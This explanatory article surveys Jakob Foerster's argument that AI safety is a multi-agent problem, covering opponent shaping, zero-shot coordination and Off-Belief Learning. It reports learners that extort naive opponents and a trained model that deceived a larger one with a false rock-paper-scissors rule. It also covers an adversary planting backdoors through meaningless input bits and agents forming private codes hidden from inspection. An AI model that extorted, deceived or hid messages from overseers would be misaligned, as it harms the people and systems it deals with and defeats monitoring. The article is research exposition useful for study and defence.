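# Jakob Foerster's argument that AI safety is a multi-agent problem

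## What Foerster claims and where he has said it

Jakob Foerster is an associate professor at the University of Oxford and one of the researchers who started deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several neural networks learn by trial and error in the same environment. He argues that AI systems in everyday use are already in this situation. A deployed system works among people and other AI systems, many of which learn from what it does, so a developer who studies it in isolation misses how they all change one another. "AI safety is a multi-agent problem" is a summary of his position, not a quotation. Foerster has made the technical part of the case repeatedly since 2017, but he has said much less explicitly about safety.

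*Agency in the Era of Learning Systems* (2019), NYU's announcement of a talk Foerster gave that April, lists two physics degrees from Cambridge, four years at Goldman Sachs and Google, and an Oxford doctorate under the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson, with internships at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. He then worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in California and joined Oxford's engineering department in autumn 2021. There he set up the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) with help from a £166,370 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI. In September 2024 he returned part-time to FAIR, by then part of Meta, according to *Deep RL and the future of AI* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025). Since June 2026 he has also led the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), a government-backed venture of Oxford, University College London and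 Imperial College London.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more reward. With one agent in a fixed environment, training is a search for the best policy. If a second agent is also learning, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, so the problem is partly one of game theory.

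Foerster's standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a general-sum game, meaning an interaction in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly agree. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these rewards, with player A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
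|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A earns one point more by defecting, whatever B does: 0 rather than −1 if B cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect, and their combined reward of −4 is the lowest in the table. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no party gains by changing only its own.

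The iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds, has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In one of them, both players use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If A defects once, A gains 1 in that round (0 instead of −1). A then goes back to cooperating, but B copies the defection, so A loses 2 (−3 instead of −1). Defecting is worthwhile only if A values a reward in the next round at less than half of the same reward now. Foerster and colleagues value it at 0.96 of the same reward now, so cooperation holds, at −1 a round for each player. Unconditional defection by both players, at −2 a round each, is also an equilibrium.

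Foerster and colleagues tested which one learning agents find by training pairs of naive learners, agents that improve their own reward as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Over 50 training runs, the average reward was −1.98 a round, almost exactly the value of permanent mutual defection. At the start of training, the other player's policy is close to random and hardly reacts to anything, so defecting earns an extra point and loses nothing later. Both learners therefore move towards defection, and once both defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

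### The argument step by step

The argument below is reconstructed from points Foerster has made in different places over several years. Steps 1 to 4 come from his own statements or from a paper he led. Step 5 goes further than anything he has explicitly said.

1. Deployed learning systems act in an environment that contains other learners. In the abstract that NYU published for his talk of April 2019, Foerster wrote that deployed systems affect each other and their users, "turning their decision making into a multi-agent problem". In May 2023 he told the podcast TalkRL that "every deployed machine learning system becomes a multi agent learning problem".

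2. What each system does becomes training data for the others. The 2017 paper already pointed to fleets of autonomous cars whose operators use data from the road to train and send out new policies. On TalkRL Foerster extended the point to language models, which generate large amounts of data in their dealings with people and with each other, data that will go into training more AI systems.

3. Each learner therefore faces a moving problem with many possible solutions. In the same interview he reduced the difficulty of multi-agent learning to "non stationarity and equilibrium selection". Non-stationarity is the problem one learner faces when other learners keep changing the environment it is learning about. Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several possible equilibria the parties end up in.

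4. Agents that each maximise their own reward can reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. Foerster and colleagues warned in 2017 that a failure to develop learning algorithms that produce reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes" once artificial agents take part in human society. An undated abstract on OxTalks, Oxford's events listing, makes the general claim that interaction among self-interested learners "commonly leads to collectively worst-case outcomes".

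5. Work on AI safety must therefore study the interaction, and not only each system by itself.

The second step separates this from textbook game theory. Any reinforcement learner that plays long enough episodes can discover how its actions change what the other party does later in the same episode. Foerster is concerned with what happens afterwards, when the other party trains on the record of the episode and its policy changes for the next encounter. A description of the game that lists only the players' last moves is then incomplete, because it omits the other player's current policy, which one's own behaviour has helped to form.

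On TalkRL, Foerster used traffic as an example. Waymo and Tesla cars share the roads and send data back to their companies' training centres, so tomorrow's Teslas drive slightly differently because of the Waymos they met today. As a cyclist in San Francisco, he knew that Waymo's cars were extremely passive, so he could ride more aggressively around them. He said a car that took account of his learning would honk and hold its ground a little more, because otherwise it would teach everyone to take the right of way and end up stuck, blocking the street.

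The cyclist story is an anecdote and the exchange between Waymo and Tesla is a thought experiment, so neither measures how large the effect is. Both make the mechanism concrete, and the cyclist story shows that the other learner can be a person. That makes the word "every" in his 2023 statement easier to defend, because even a model that its developer never retrains has users who adapt to it. The remedy Foerster describes is good for Waymo and perhaps for traffic as a whole, but he did not address whether a more assertive car is safer for the cyclist.

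An adversary can influence a learning agent while controlling very little of its training data. On TalkRL, Foerster described an experiment by his group in which the adversary controlled only some meaningless bits attached to the agent's observations. It could not act in the environment or change anyone's rewards, but it could still disrupt the agent's learning, speed it up, or plant a backdoor for steering the agent later. He compared the bits to Reddit posts, or to stock market orders placed too far from the current price to matter, which end up in training sets because nobody thinks to check them.

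Foerster also identifies two settings where the problem does not arise. If one party controls every agent on a team and they all share a goal, the task is to find the joint policy with the highest reward, which is formally a single-agent problem. If two players have strictly opposed interests, as in two-player poker, any Nash equilibrium will do, because a player who follows it cannot be beaten on average. Finding the solution may take enormous computation in either case, but it is clear what counts as a solution. The remaining cases are general-sum games and cooperation with partners whose policies one does not control. Foerster studies the second as zero-shot coordination. Most dealings between AI systems from competing companies, or between an AI system and a member of the public, fall into one of these two groups. Copies of one model that a single developer deploys on a joint task may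 not, at least in their dealings with each other.

The evidence for bad joint outcomes is solid but narrow. On TalkRL, Foerster said that naive learners "invariably" learn to defect; the 2017 paper's wording, "with high probability", is safer. The paper found the same pattern in a slightly more complex game of collecting coins on a grid. The learners were small networks that started from random settings. A language model starts from a vast body of human writing, including a good deal about reciprocity and keeping promises, so it may not learn to defect in the same way. The experiments do show that everyone can be harmed even when each agent does its own job competently, without malice or malfunction. The forecast of disaster in society at large is an extrapolation from these results.

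Foerster's clearest remark about safety in the interview concerns hidden messages. Agents that train together tend to develop private signals. He imagined a fleet of self-driving cars, trained in simulation, that turn out to be gossiping about people through their indicators, and said that AI systems exchanging obscure information might be "an AI safety issue". He raised the same worry about language models that pass each other messages with a second meaning. Inspecting a single car or model might not reveal such a code, because the code exists only between agents.

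He sees some use in measures aimed at one system. He joked in the same conversation that he does not want his robot vacuum cleaner to be able to build a dirty bomb, and said that for safety reasons he would often rather deploy a narrow policy than a large language model. When Cashin-Garbutt asked him in January 2025 how he makes sure his lab's methods are safe, he talked about open science and did not mention interaction among agents. The fifth step is a fair inference from what he has said, and it fits the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which he co-wrote with many others. But it is not a doctrine that he repeats whenever safety comes up.

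### Interaction as a source of capability

Foerster was first drawn to interacting agents by an interest in intelligence rather than by their dangers. He told TalkRL that he started his doctorate with the intuition that interaction among intelligent agents drove the growth of intelligence, and that language is the highest form of that interaction. In 2016 he and colleagues trained agents to invent their own communication protocols, which he hoped would lead from playing Atari games to abstract thought.

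He now concedes that this was the slower route. Training large models on human text brought machines to roughly human ability at many tasks sooner, and he said a colleague who had kept urging him to try a bigger network had been right. He still applies the older idea to what comes next. Human abilities arose through biological and cultural evolution among many interacting individuals, and the text on which language models train is a record of the results. He suggested that to go far beyond that record, rather than match it, systems may have to generate their own data, train in simulation, and perhaps learn from each other. He presented this as something he could imagine and said it was an open question how far current methods would go without it.

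Foerster has continued to pursue the idea. Cashin-Garbutt describes the team he joined at Meta in 2024 as investigating "multi-agent approaches to universal intelligence". He appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in February 2025, and the episode's chapter list in Metacast's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025) includes emergent intelligence in multi-agent systems and a comparison of swarms with a single, monolithic general AI. If he is right, tests of a model on its own would understate what a group of such models can learn to do, though he did not draw this consequence for safety on TalkRL.

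### His work since 2025

Foerster's expectations about the pace of AI have changed a lot. Harris (2020), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the future of AI*, reported after an interview that Foerster thought fully general AI might be a century off. By December 2025 he was writing about how to reach superintelligence safely. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper with the Meta researcher Jason Weston, argue against building AI that improves itself without human involvement. They instead propose "co-improvement", in which developers would train and test AI systems specifically for doing AI research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. They expect this to be faster, because humans and machines currently have different strengths, and safer, because people can steer at each stage and notice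 when the system's goal leaves out human needs.

The proposal is linked to Foerster's older argument. Weston and Foerster place it near existing work on cooperative AI, with research as a special case of cooperation, and they describe a relationship in which each side improves the other. Since 2017, Foerster has studied pairs of learners that shape each other's development. But the paper does not mention non-stationarity or the choice among equilibria, and the danger it describes is an autonomous system with the wrong goal, the traditional worry about a single AI. It also reports no experiments, so the claim that co-improvement would be faster and safer is supported only by argument.

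BOLD continues in this direction. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) names three lines of research: alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks, robots that learn from limited data, and "human-centric learning", which will train AI systems to work with people, including as partners in scientific research. In his statement at the launch, Foerster spoke of efficiency, openness and AI that is "better aligned with human needs", but did not mention interaction between AI systems.

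## Opponent shaping: influencing how another agent learns

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to influence how another agent learns. Researchers use "opponent" for any other player, including a partner. The technique is Foerster's main answer to the problem that naive learners drift into mutual defection.

Ordinary reinforcement learning already accounts for an agent's influence on another agent's next action, such as a tit-for-tat partner's response to a defection. A naive learner does not account for its influence on the policy its partner will have after retraining. When the host of TalkRL described shaping as influence on the other player's future policy, Foerster corrected him, saying it is influence on the other player's "learning step".

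### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues built this effect into the training rule in their 2017 method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total discounted reward each agent can expect, given both policies. A naive learner finds the small change to θ₁ that would raise V₁ fastest if θ₂ stayed the same, and takes a step in that direction:

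θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. But agent 2 is about to take a step of its own. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, that step will be

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

Agent 1 should therefore try to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after agent 2 has learned. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

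Agent 1 has some control over Δθ₂, because the direction in which agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Substituting for Δθ₂ and differentiating with respect to θ₁, with ∇₂V₁ treated as a constant for simplicity, gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the last term, which is new, ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning. Their product pushes agent 1 to behave in ways that steer agent 2's learning to agent 1's benefit.

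Suppose that, in a simplified prisoner's dilemma, B cooperates with some probability regardless of earlier moves and can only learn to raise or lower that probability. A reacts only to B's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by r if B cooperated than if B defected. B loses one point now by cooperating, but makes A more likely to cooperate in the next round. A's cooperation is worth two points to B, so B gains 2 × 0.96 × r on average. B therefore learns to cooperate if r is above about 0.52 and to defect if it is below. A naive learner in A's position ignores how r affects B's learning. With B's policy held fixed, A only loses a point by returning B's cooperation, so it learns to stop. The extra term in LOLA pushes A the other way, because a larger r makes B learn to cooperate more, which benefits A.

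In the experiment with 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 each would get if both always cooperated, while naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

They also checked whether one agent would gain by adopting LOLA alone. In this game it did, and its opponent gained too. Two naive learners each scored −1.99. When one of them was replaced by a LOLA agent, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the remaining naive learner scored −1.54.

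On TalkRL, Foerster named three limits of LOLA: it assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, it looks only one learning step ahead, and it requires higher-order derivatives because it differentiates through the other agent's learning step. Differentiating through that step normally requires access to the other agent's parameters and rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. The 2017 paper also tested LOLA with parameters estimated from the other agent's observed behaviour. In the coin-collecting game, where the cooperative choice is to pick up coins of one's own colour, about 60% of the coins agents picked up were their own colour when they used estimates, down from about 80% with the true parameters.

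The first limit can be dangerous, because two LOLA agents each treat the other as naive. Timon Willi, Foerster and two colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA* (2022), because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses a point to the other, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents learned to drive straight ahead to force the other driver to swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing against each other averaged −85.96 each.

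### M-FOS and meta-self-play

Lu and colleagues at Oxford, including Foerster, designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) to remove all three limits. They treat the learning process as a meta-game played on top of the original game. Its state is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last episode. A move is the choice of a policy for the whole next episode, and the payoff is the reward from that episode. The other agent then learns from the episode by its own method, which produces the next state. In the simple games, a full run of the meta-game lasted 100 episodes, and the M-FOS agent learned by trial and error which sequence of policies brought the highest total reward. It needs no formula for how the other agent learns, and it can give up reward early to earn more later. The M-FOS agent could still see the other agent's policy in the simple games, but in the coin game it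 had only the record of past play.

Lu and colleagues ran every method against every other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with these average rewards per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
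| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS exploited the naive learner, which ended up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between outright defection and a policy that still gave some reward for cooperating. The naive learner improves its policy in small steps, so it was always adapting to a policy that the M-FOS agent had already changed.

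Faster learning did not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues built an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best reply, and M-FOS still averaged −0.71. M-FOS had learned a strategy close to the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. These link the two players' rewards so that the victim does best by cooperating while the extortioner gains more.

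The result against LOLA is less settled than it appears in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two search methods and reported the better score for each pairing. A genetic algorithm found the policy that exploits LOLA. With a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. How much a shaper exploits its opponent can therefore depend on how well its developer searches for a policy.

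Two M-FOS agents cooperate, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues found this using meta-self-play, in which two M-FOS agents learn to shape each other. Simply training them together is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on the starting point, so each agent at first met only naive learners, which the researchers gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes training against naive learners and meta-self-play as two different algorithms, the first commonly leading to exploitation and the second to reciprocity. Foerster told TalkRL that the cooperation is an empirical finding without theoretical results behind it. He believes the agents come close to a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, but nobody has proved that they do or that such an equilibrium must be cooperative.

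A shaper may not even need to take part in the game. In the *Adversarial Cheap Talk* experiment, an adversary influenced a learner by controlling only meaningless bits of its input. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) attribute this influence to how neural networks generalise. A learner that stores a separate table entry for every situation is provably immune, but modern AI systems do not work that way.

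### Shaping between language models

These experiments left open whether language models would also learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They disguised the prisoner's dilemma by removing its name and calling the actions A and B, and they added two games about dividing items. In the dilemma, all the models initially cooperated to some extent. Standard reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward, led to greedy play in all three games. This largely answers the doubt about whether Foerster's early result applies to language models, at least for small models and simple games.

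Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, were the first to test whether one language model could shape another. They used two copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. The copies played matches of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its policy after each match and the shaper only after every five, so the shaper's training reflected the effect of its play on the opponent's learning. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes. Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and scored 1.00 a round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five training runs. As with M-FOS, the opponent would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1 a round. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not achieve the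 same effect, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

The same method also produced cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets less than one who hunts a hare. Ordinary learners mostly hunted hares and earned an average reward of 1.30, while a shaper and its opponent each earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The shaper led its opponent to cooperate, which raised the opponent's reward from 1.00 to 2.86.

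Piche and colleagues used a different method, Advantage Alignment, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. Standard training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγP₁A₂

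where A₂ is the other agent's advantage at that moment, P₁ is a discounted sum of the first agent's past advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If things have been going well for the first agent, P₁ is positive and training reinforces actions that help the other side. If they have been going badly, P₁ is negative and training favours actions that hurt it. This is the logic of tit-for-tat, and it avoids LOLA's costly higher-order derivatives.

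With this term, Qwen models of seven billion parameters averaged 2.96 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and trained a new learner against them. The learner came to cooperate because no other strategy earned more. When the frozen opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner found a way to cheat it. In one of the games, a rock-paper-scissors hand decides which player values the coins more. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

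Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. Training also requires access to the other agents' advantages, which developers of competing systems would not normally share. The trained agents somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1 in the game with messages.

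The method has also worked with more than two agents. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated economy in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. The method produced more total wealth than standard methods, but only after the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation. Without that change, the simulation was not a social dilemma.

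### Does shaping make AI systems safer?

An obvious objection to opponent shaping is that a method for influencing how others learn is also a method for manipulating them. In experiments, M-FOS exploits naive learners and cooperates with other M-FOS agents, and Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained both results with one algorithm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a blog post on which Foerster commented before publication, accepts the objection. It says that M-FOS extorts weaker learners unless its designers prevent it, and warns that people could use M-FOS against AI systems already in operation. A shaper also doesn't need access to its target's internals. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule that, once deployed, uses only the agent's own experience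 and payoffs. It came first overall in their tournament, which included methods that can see their opponents' policies or parameters.

Foerster replied on TalkRL that exploitation "would actually incentivize others to use" M-FOS, and that a population of M-FOS agents would cooperate. The figures in the table support him for this one game. Two naive learners earn −1.98 each. If one adopts M-FOS, its reward rises to −0.51 and the other's falls to −2.14. That agent can then raise its reward to −1.01 by adopting M-FOS too, which leaves both better off than when they were naive learners.

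Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google reported independent evidence for the mechanism in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents could adapt to an opponent within a single match, which made them open to extortion. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that spent half their matches against other learners and half against a wide range of fixed strategies also ended up cooperating, but without that variety they ended up defecting against each other.

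The reply still assumes a lot. The first adopter's reward falls from −0.51 to −1.01 when its victim adopts the same method, so it has a reason to keep the method to itself or develop a better one. A better one may be possible. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues found that a more sophisticated version of LOLA gained nothing against LOLA, but in 2022 M-FOS exploited LOLA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post raises the possibility of a "meta-M-FOS" that would exploit M-FOS, and notes that the rising cost of defence could widen existing inequalities in access to AI.

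The reply also assumes that shapers cooperate when they meet, and the evidence for this comes mainly from agents that trained together. Whenever Lee and colleagues trained their rule against itself, they gave both copies the average of their two rewards, which partly built the cooperation into the training. Nobody has shown that shapers trained separately by competing companies for different purposes would cooperate, and the behavior of the two LOLA agents in the game of Chicken suggests that they might not.

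The reply is weakest when the other party is a person. Someone dealing with a company's AI system cannot adopt M-FOS, and the system may have learned from far more encounters than any one customer will have. People have some defences. The foundation's post cites research by Manfred Milinski in which some players accepted lower payoffs to punish an extortioner, which can make extortion unprofitable if the two meet again. People can also refuse to deal with the system or complain to a regulator. But these defences all depend on noticing the exploitation, and a good extortion strategy makes cooperation the victim's best choice at every point. Even in Foerster's example of a Waymo that honks at pushy cyclists, a machine is training a person, and whether that is good for the cyclist depends on what the car's developer wants.

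Protection for people therefore has to come largely from the shaper's own objective. When the Oxford researchers trained M-FOS to maximise the average reward of both players, it led every opponent they tested into full cooperation. But such objectives need careful design. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected. Choosing the right objective and making sure that a system pursues it is the task of single-agent alignment, which aims to make one AI system do what its developers or users intend. So where a shaper faces a person, Foerster's multi-agent method depends on single-agent alignment, which he argues is insufficient by itself.

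## Zero-shot coordination: working with an unfamiliar partner

Opponent shaping deals with conflicts of interest, but two agents with the same goal can still fail if each has learned a different way of reaching it. Foerster studies this problem as zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently trained partner at their first meeting.

### The lever game

Foerster's standard example comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020), which he co-wrote. Two players each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. The players can see each lever's payoff, and the levers are otherwise identical.

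In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself or with teammates trained alongside it. A team trained this way settles on one of the 1.0 levers and then earns 1.0 every time. A second team, trained separately, is equally likely to settle on any of the nine. If members of the two teams are paired, they match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average, the same as two strangers choosing at random among the nine. Both could have earned 0.9 by choosing the odd lever, the only one each can be sure the other will recognise.

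All ten matching pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, so this is a problem of equilibrium selection. Training for team performance never selects the 0.9 lever, because the team can always do better with another lever. A perfect score in self-play therefore does not predict success with a new partner, and in this game the policies with the highest team score fail with strangers.

On TalkRL, Foerster extended the game to many rounds in which the players see each other's choices. Over 100 rounds, a team trained together has about 9¹⁰⁰ equally good sequences of levers, and almost none would be easy to explain to a newcomer. He expects people would do something simpler, such as deciding at random which of them will copy the other's last choice.

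Foerster models helping a human in the same way, as a cooperative game with a hidden goal. The human and the robot share the human's reward, but the robot cannot observe it. The robot also cannot control the human's policy, so it is in the same position as the stranger at the levers. He assumes that single-agent alignment has succeeded and the robot is trying to serve the human's goal. The robot can still fail if one misreads the other.

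### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with partners that label equivalent options differently. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The program draws a random relabelling for each player at the start of each training episode, so one player's third lever may be the other's seventh, and otherwise trains as usual.

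Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels reshuffled. Under Other-Play, an agent that always pulls a particular 1.0 lever matches its partner one time in nine, while an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever matches every time, so training favours the 0.9 lever.

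Hu and colleagues proved that if one developer uses Other-Play, a second developer can do no better than to use it too. The proof does not cover meeting an agent that a competitor trained in ordinary self-play. The developer also has to know the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues noted in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding them is computationally hard. Darius Muglich, Foerster and two colleagues later extended the method to learned symmetries that go beyond relabelling, in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025).

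### Hanabi

Most tests of these methods use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to play each colour in order, earning one point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team has eight hint tokens and regains some by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game, and most of the studies below score such a game as zero.

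Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, "this card is green" can also mean "play it now". Agents in self-play invent much stranger codes. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, the first agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second understood it as "play your second card".

Researchers measure how much performance drops with an unfamiliar partner using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Twelve agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play, with the five colours treated as interchangeable labels, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised it to 17.65. Combining the two raised it to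 22.07, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement in the best result.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They kept their points even if they lost all their lives. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in three.

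Other-Play blocks only the codes that depend on telling equivalent labels apart. It stops agents from giving "blue" and "red" different meanings, but they can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", as one Other-Play agent learned to do.

### Off-Belief Learning

The method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*, again with Foerster, attacks private codes at their source. In ordinary training, a player's actions depend on what that player can see. Its partner can therefore learn to read hidden information from those actions, and a code develops. Off-Belief Learning removes this link from the training targets, in four steps:

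1. The agent estimates which cards it might be holding, as if all past actions had been random. A random hint still reveals that a card is red, because the rules force hints to be true. The choice of that hint over another reveals nothing.
2. The program draws one possible hand from this estimate.
3. It simulates the agent's next action and the partner's reply from that imagined position, with both using the policy they are currently learning.
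4. It trains the agent on the simulated result instead of on what happened in the real game.

The agent thus treats the past as random but expects sensible play in the future, so it still learns to give useful hints.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier that blocks Bob's view, or end the game and take 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can also decline to guess and take 0.5. Self-play teams use the light, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so players from different runs score 10 or −10 about equally often. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random, so he learns nothing from it. Alice removes the barrier instead,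 and the pair reliably earns 5.

A given assumption about past play provably leads to only one policy, so separate training runs should reach the same one. Developers can then bring back conventions in a controlled way. A level 2 agent assumes that past actions came from a level 1 agent instead of a random one, so it can infer that a partner probably hinted at a card because the card was useful. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on.

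The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot imitates human games from an online platform. The self-play agents used a different network design, so the comparison with them is approximate.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
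| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score shows that a team can get nearly 21 points without conventions. By level 4, the conventions barely lower the cross-play score, and the agents also play better with Clone Bot.

However, Off-Belief Learning does not replace Other-Play. Its uniqueness proof covers turn-based games, and it would not solve the lever game. If the partner has chosen at random among ten levers, a 1.0 lever is worth 0.1 on average and the odd lever only 0.09, so the agent would again guess among the nine 1.0 levers.

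A larger test supports the results with human-like partners. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), including Foerster, built stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games. Off-Belief Learning, which used no human data, scored 21.04 with these stand-ins. The best method that learned from a small released sample of human games scored 19.41, Other-Play scored 13.91 and ordinary self-play scored 10.16. The stand-ins are still programs, and they imitate one online community with its own conventions. The researchers leave a comparison with real players for later work.

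An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), did use real people. Two agents that drew on human games outscored expert players at Hanabi with strangers, although experts did better when their partner was another expert. Hu and colleagues say their method does not capture how people adapt to each other and invent conventions during a game. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) used the Off-Belief Learning hierarchy to locate conventions and found that the number of levels of reasoning alone does not explain the difference between humans and agents.

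### Keeping messages literal

Foerster connects this work to safety through his worry about private signals, as in his example of self-driving cars that use their indicators to pass hidden messages to each other. On TalkRL he suggested that something like Off-Belief Learning could one day ensure that language models use messages to each other literally. If one system tells another that they should increase GDP by 5%, the message should mean that, and not be code for having found a way to bring down humanity.

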